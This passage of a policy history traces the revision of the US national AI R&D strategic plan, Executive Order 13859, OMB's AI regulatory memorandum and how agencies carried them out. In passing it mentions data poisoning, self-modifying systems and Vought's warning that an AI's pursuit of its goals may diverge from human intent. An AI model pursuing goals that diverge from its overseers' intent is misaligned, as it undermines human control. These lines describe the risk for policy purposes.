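| 3. Ethics, law and society | Research on trustworthy AI that involves lawyers, philosophers and social scientists |
| 4. Safety and security | Defenses against attacks on AI; safety checks throughout a system's life |
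| 5. Data and testing | Bias and privacy in data sets; shared computing resources |
| 6. Standards and benchmarks | Better measures of trustworthiness; federal involvement in international standards |
| 7. Research workforce | Training for people who use AI as well as those who develop it; wider participation by underrepresented groups |
| 8. Public–private partnerships | An entirely new strategy |

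The eighth strategy came from the comments, many of which asked the government to work more closely with companies. It covers joint research projects, basic research partly funded by industry, shared facilities, and training. It matches the third function in the Select Committee's charter, so the administration probably needed little persuading to include it.

The seventh box partly restored subjects missing from the charter, including education and diversity. But it reported no federal study of the AI workforce, though the policy report and the research plan had both recommended one in 2016. The original text below the box still stated that no official data on that workforce existed.

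The 2019 plan omits the two recommendations that closed the 2016 plan. The first was on coordinating research, and the 2019 plan treats the new chain of command as the answer to it. The second called for a study of the workforce.

### Long-term safety and value alignment

The revised plan kept the passage on long-term safety and value alignment word for word, including its research agenda for systems that might rewrite their own software and its most ambitious item, "value frameworks that are provably resistant to self-modification".

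Most of the new box in the safety strategy concerns problems that researchers had already demonstrated, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a system learns from. The box doesn't discuss self-improvement. But the revised plan also calls for methods of containing and evaluating AI that would "scale to match the capability and complexity of AI", and its box on people working with AI describes value alignment as an open research area. The plan therefore keeps the 2016 agenda on long-term risk and adds a little to it, but doesn't describe what the government had done about it since then.

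They changed the executive summary more. The 2016 summary of the safety strategy began with the principle that people need assurance that a system is safe before it is widely used. The 2019 summary instead calls for more knowledge of how to design safe and trustworthy systems. The principle is still in the body of the plan, and a research plan could not have stopped a company from releasing a product. But someone who read only the summary would now find a research goal instead of a condition for using AI. The edit fits Kratsios's opposition to early rules, although the writers didn't explain it.

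The text reused in the 2019 plan includes old forecasts, such as the statement that most AI researchers believed general AI was "still decades away". The box above that statement gives no newer estimate, which regular reports on milestones could have supplied.

### Who wrote the new plan

Six of the 22 people on the 2019 writing team were also credited for work on the 2016 plan. Lynne Parker had led the 2016 task force with Jason Matheny, Garris had been a member, and Faisal D'Souza of NITRD's coordination office had been its technical coordinator. Erin Kenneally of Homeland Security and David Kuehn of Transportation had helped to write, edit or review the text. James Kurose of the National Science Foundation had signed the cover letter as a co-chair of NITRD's subcommittee. Matheny wasn't on the 2019 team, but he joined the Select Committee in 2018 as head of the intelligence agencies' research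 office.

All six worked for agencies in 2016, so the turnover at the White House hadn't removed them. Their presence helps explain why the two plans are so similar. Even without them, the respondents' support for the original strategies would have made a complete rewrite hard to justify. The strategies also outlasted the Trump administration. NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), published under President Joe Biden, found the 2019 list broadly valid and added a ninth strategy, on international cooperation.

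By the time the 2019 plan came out, Parker, one of the 2016 plan's two lead authors, had moved from the National Science Foundation to OSTP. She was now its assistant director for AI and a co-chair of the MLAI Subcommittee. The White House office had lost nearly all of its technology staff in early 2017.

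## The February 2019 executive order and how far it was carried out

By autumn 2018 the administration had a committee for AI research and was revising the 2016 research plan, but Trump had not issued an AI strategy of his own. On February 11, 2019, he signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative.

### Pressure for a presidential order

Some of the pressure came from inside the cabinet. In May 2018, shortly after Kratsios announced the Select Committee, Defense Secretary James Mattis sent Trump a memo urging him to create a "whole of country" AI strategy, MeriTalk reported. *James Mattis Asks White House to Develop National AI Strategy* (Edwards, 2018) reports that he also asked for a presidential commission, and VentureBeat (2018) adds that he thought the United States wasn't keeping pace with China. All three accounts repeat one New York Times story of August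 26, 2018, but the newspaper had obtained the memo, so there is little reason to doubt that Mattis wrote it.

The influence of Mattis's memo on the order is hard to judge. Trump signed the order nine months after the memo, when Mattis had already left the Pentagon, and he put the existing Select Committee in charge instead of appointing a commission. China's 2017 plan and the complaints of American researchers would have been reasons to act even without the memo.

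### How the order works

The text, the Federal Register's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), opens with five principles. The United States should achieve technological breakthroughs in AI, develop technical standards and remove barriers to using AI, train workers, earn public trust while protecting civil liberties and privacy, and open foreign markets while keeping critical technology away from rivals. Trump then set agencies six objectives, and most of the order consists of specific duties under them:

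1. **Research.** Agencies that fund research must consider AI a priority when they plan their budgets.
2. **Data and computing.** All agencies must look for federal data and models that outside researchers could use. Six agencies, including Defense, Energy and NASA, must give AI projects priority on their most powerful computers where appropriate.
3. **Barriers to use.** OMB must tell agencies how to approach the regulation of AI, and agencies with regulatory powers must then submit plans for following its advice.
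4. **Standards.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology must plan the government's part in writing technical standards for AI.
5. **Workforce.** Agencies that award educational grants must consider AI a priority in existing fellowship and service programs, with a preference for American citizens.
6. **Protection.** The national security adviser must organize a plan to protect American AI technology from foreign adversaries, under a separate memorandum that Trump signed the same day.

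The Select Committee coordinates work under the order, and its co-chairs decide which agencies must carry it out. The order doesn't list those agencies, which later made it hard to tell which ones had failed to comply.

Trump provided no money for these duties, and only Congress could have appropriated it. He told research agencies to budget an amount "appropriate for this prioritization", but set no figure and made the order subject to the availability of appropriations. An agency with a flat budget could therefore spend more on AI only by spending less on something else. The reporting rules were more demanding. Each year, within 90 days of receiving their appropriations, agencies had to identify the programs the AI priority covered and estimate the spending on each. This requirement addressed the earlier lack of figures on AI spending.

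The order also defines "artificial intelligence" oddly, as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", including research, prototypes, data sets and standards. This circular definition makes some sense in instructions about budgets, but much less in the part on regulation, which concerns private companies' products. OMB's regulatory memorandum instead used a definition from the 2018 defense authorization act, which describes what AI systems do, such as learning from experience or performing tasks without much human oversight.

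Several of the order's duties continue recommendations from 2016, especially those on long-term research, open data and standards. The protection plan is new. The order omits the 2016 proposal to watch for AI milestones and does not address autonomous weapons or benefits for people who lose their jobs to automation.

### What officials delivered, and when

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, by three Stanford researchers (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), is the best public account of how the order was carried out. Its findings and the dates on the documents show that officials met one of the order's five main deadlines and missed at least three.

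| Task | Who was responsible | Due | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice asking the public which federal data to improve or open | OMB | May 12, 2019 (90 days) | About two months late |
| Plan to protect American AI technology | National security adviser | June 11, 2019 (120 days) | No known public version |
| Report on cloud computing for federally funded AI research | Select Committee | August 10, 2019 (180 days) | Late 2020, more than a year late |
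| Plan for federal work on AI standards | National Institute of Standards and Technology | August 10, 2019 (180 days) | August 9, 2019 |
| Memorandum on regulating AI | OMB | August 10, 2019 (180 days) | Draft in January 2020, final version on November 17, 2020 |

The missing protection plan may well exist but be classified, which Trump allowed. The standards plan was the only one of the five that officials clearly finished on time. It probably helped that developing standards was already the institute's job. The regulatory memorandum, by contrast, needed coordination among four White House offices and a round of public comment. OMB later told agencies to use the standards plan to direct their own standards work.

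The order set other deadlines that are harder to check. For example, the Select Committee had 90 days to send recommendations on AI education to the council's education committee, and OMB had 120 days to update its guidance on agencies' inventories of data and source code. Lawrence and colleagues couldn't tell from public documents whether officials had met the requirements on data access or education.

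### The regulatory memorandum

Delays at both the draft and final stages weakened the president's instruction to OMB to issue a memorandum. OMB issued the draft on January 7, 2020, five months after the final version was due (Broccolo, *US Office of Management and Budget Issues a Memorandum*). OMB's director, Russell Vought, sent agencies the final text ten months later, two weeks after Trump lost the 2020 election (Vought, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, 2020).

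Vought asked agencies to consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. He told them to avoid holding AI to "an impossibly high standard" and to compare its risks with those of the people or systems it would replace. If a self-driving car crashed less often than human drivers, for instance, the rules should presumably allow it. He suggested alternatives to regulation, including voluntary standards, pilot programs and waivers of existing rules. He also said agencies could sometimes use their powers against inconsistent or burdensome state laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) fairly described the approach as "light-touch".

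But the memorandum is more balanced than Kratsios's 2018 remark about "imaginary beasts". Vought's ten principles include public participation, fairness, transparency, and safety and security. In an appendix, he warned that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent", the problem that the 2016 research plan had called value alignment. For riskier systems, he suggested that agencies consider backup systems, controls on what the AI can do, and ways to detect its failures. He limited the memorandum to "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and excluded the government's own use of AI.

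These were principles for agencies to consider, so their effect depended on the plans agencies had to submit. Each plan was to list the agency's legal powers over AI, the information it collected from companies, any regulatory barriers companies and others had identified, and any rules it was considering. Vought set a deadline of May 17, 2021 and told agencies to publish the plans on their websites.

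By November 2022, only five of the 41 agencies that Lawrence and colleagues examined had published a plan. Health and Human Services was the most thorough, identifying 11 laws that gave it some power over AI and describing four planned regulatory actions. Veterans Affairs and the Environmental Protection Agency also gave some detail. The US Agency for International Development identified no relevant powers or planned rules. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section, and its *M-21-06* (2021), a web page dated three months after the deadline, states that the department "has no information in response". Lawrence and colleagues still counted this as a published plan.

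The Transportation Department's missing plan was more serious, because its agencies regulate aircraft and vehicle safety. The department seems to have submitted one eventually. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the department had sent plans to OMB to achieve consistency with OMB's guidance. GAO's summary doesn't name the memorandum, but the wording matches this requirement.

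The figure of five out of 41 is based on a list of agencies that the researchers compiled themselves from the cabinet departments, the independent regulators and the international development agency. The Select Committee's co-chairs were supposed to decide which agencies the requirement covered, but the researchers asked a committee member for the list and got no answer. Some of the 36 agencies without plans may therefore not have been required to produce one, though any reasonable list would almost certainly include Transportation.

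Both administrations are to blame. The plans were due four months into Joe Biden's presidency, and his officials didn't make most agencies publish them. But if OMB had issued the memorandum on time, the plans would have been due in February 2020, when Trump still had almost a year in office.

### The Stanford count

The Stanford researchers checked the whole order in the same way, together with two measures from December 2020: Trump's order on the government's own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act. They read the three texts line by line and listed every instruction to a federal body, 45 in all. Between late October and mid-November 2022, they searched public sources for evidence that officials had carried out each one. Where an instruction was vague, they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt.

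The researchers could confirm that officials had met about 27 percent of the 45 requirements. Officials had missed the deadline for another 16 percent, and the researchers couldn't determine the status of the remaining 58 percent. For the 2019 order alone, they confirmed 39 percent, found that officials had missed 4 percent and couldn't determine the status of 57 percent. Those shares are consistent with nine, one and 13 of 23 requirements. The headings in the published table are reversed, as the accompanying text makes clear.

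The 2019 order had the best record of the three. The AI in Government Act had the worst, although Congress had passed it. Officials had met none of its four requirements with deadlines, and all of those deadlines fell during Biden's presidency. The results therefore don't suggest that Trump's officials were unusually careless. The 39 percent includes work finished late, such as the cloud computing report.

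For the large unknown share, officials may have done the work without publishing it, or they may not have done it. Many of the order's instructions were to "consider" or "explore" something, which an agency can do without leaving a public record. Lawrence and colleagues blamed vague instructions and a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leaders. The 2019 order did not provide agencies with more staff for the new duties.

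GAO reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that agencies still hadn't met all the federal requirements on AI. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, which had carried out four of them by July 2025.

### Reactions in 2019

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Elsa Kania's think tank, welcomed the order in *The White House and Defense Department unveiled AI strategies. Now what?* (2019) as a shift within the executive branch, but called on Congress to provide enough resources for a lasting national strategy. Funding was the order's obvious weakness. NITRD's AI budgets, published in September 2019, showed a request of nearly $1 billion for civilian research in fiscal 2020. In February 2020, the White House proposed doubling civilian AI research spending by fiscal 2022. The administration did ask for more money, which answers part of the criticism. But these figures were requests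 to Congress, and they can't be compared directly with the Obama administration's total for 2015, which could include unclassified defense work.

Unlike the Obama reports, the order also offered nothing to help foreign researchers come to the United States or stay there. Trump sought to address the shortage of talent by training Americans, and he told the Select Committee to focus its education recommendations on citizens. That could eventually enlarge the workforce, but training a researcher takes years.

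Critics also wanted more detail. Nine months after the order, Axios' *The unanswered questions in America's AI strategy* (2019) argued that basic questions were still holding back a coherent strategy, including how far Western companies and researchers should work with foreign counterparts who might use AI for repression. The order favors cooperation with allies and protection against adversaries, but doesn't explain how to balance the two in a particular research project. The protection plan may have done so, but companies and universities hadn't seen it and so couldn't follow it. In 2023 the Stanford researchers found that the United States still had no single national AI strategy, only several documents that together gave some direction, although the Trump administration had called its initiative "a coordinated Federal Government strategy".

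### From the 2020 Act to December 2026

Congress wrote much of this work into law with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, so a president can no longer let those duties lapse by doing nothing. The act requires the president to support AI research and education and coordinate agencies' work until January 2031. It also requires OSTP to have an office for the initiative, and that office opened in January 2021. Biden left the 2019 order in place and updated the research plan in 2023. That October, he also issued a much longer AI order, with more than 100 requirements for agencies. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025 but kept his own 2019 order.

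In July 2025, GAO still listed the 2019 order and the OMB memorandum among the sources of agencies' AI requirements. It also listed the MLAI Subcommittee and the Select Committee, which had continued past the 2020 expiry date in its first charter. The subcommittee's duties, as GAO describes them, include several from 2016 that the Select Committee's charter had left out, such as coordinating the government's own use of AI, promoting diversity in the workforce and reporting each year on federal AI applications. Those duties had therefore survived, at least on paper. There is no sign that Trump has revoked the order since then, so it is very probably still in force in December 2026. The Select Committee probably still exists too, though less certainly, because a committee's charter can expire without any announcement.

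Kratsios returned to the White House as OSTP's director, and the Senate confirmed him on March 25, 2025, according to the House Science Committee (2026). That July, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a new edition of the research plan. The American Institute of Physics' news service AIP reported that the new edition was to prioritize making AI systems more interpretable, controllable and robust, so it kept some of the 2016 plan's safety agenda. OSTP doesn't appear to have published it. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, wrote in August 2026 that OSTP "still owes an AI plan", which may mean this one. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that the administration had completed seven of the action plan's 103 recommendations by August 27 and partly carried out 54. Another 33 couldn't be judged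 because there was too little public evidence, much as the Stanford researchers had found with the 2019 order.

AI's place in the budget is more secure than it was in 2017. Kratsios and Vought put AI and quantum computing at the top of the research priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research, but overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026).
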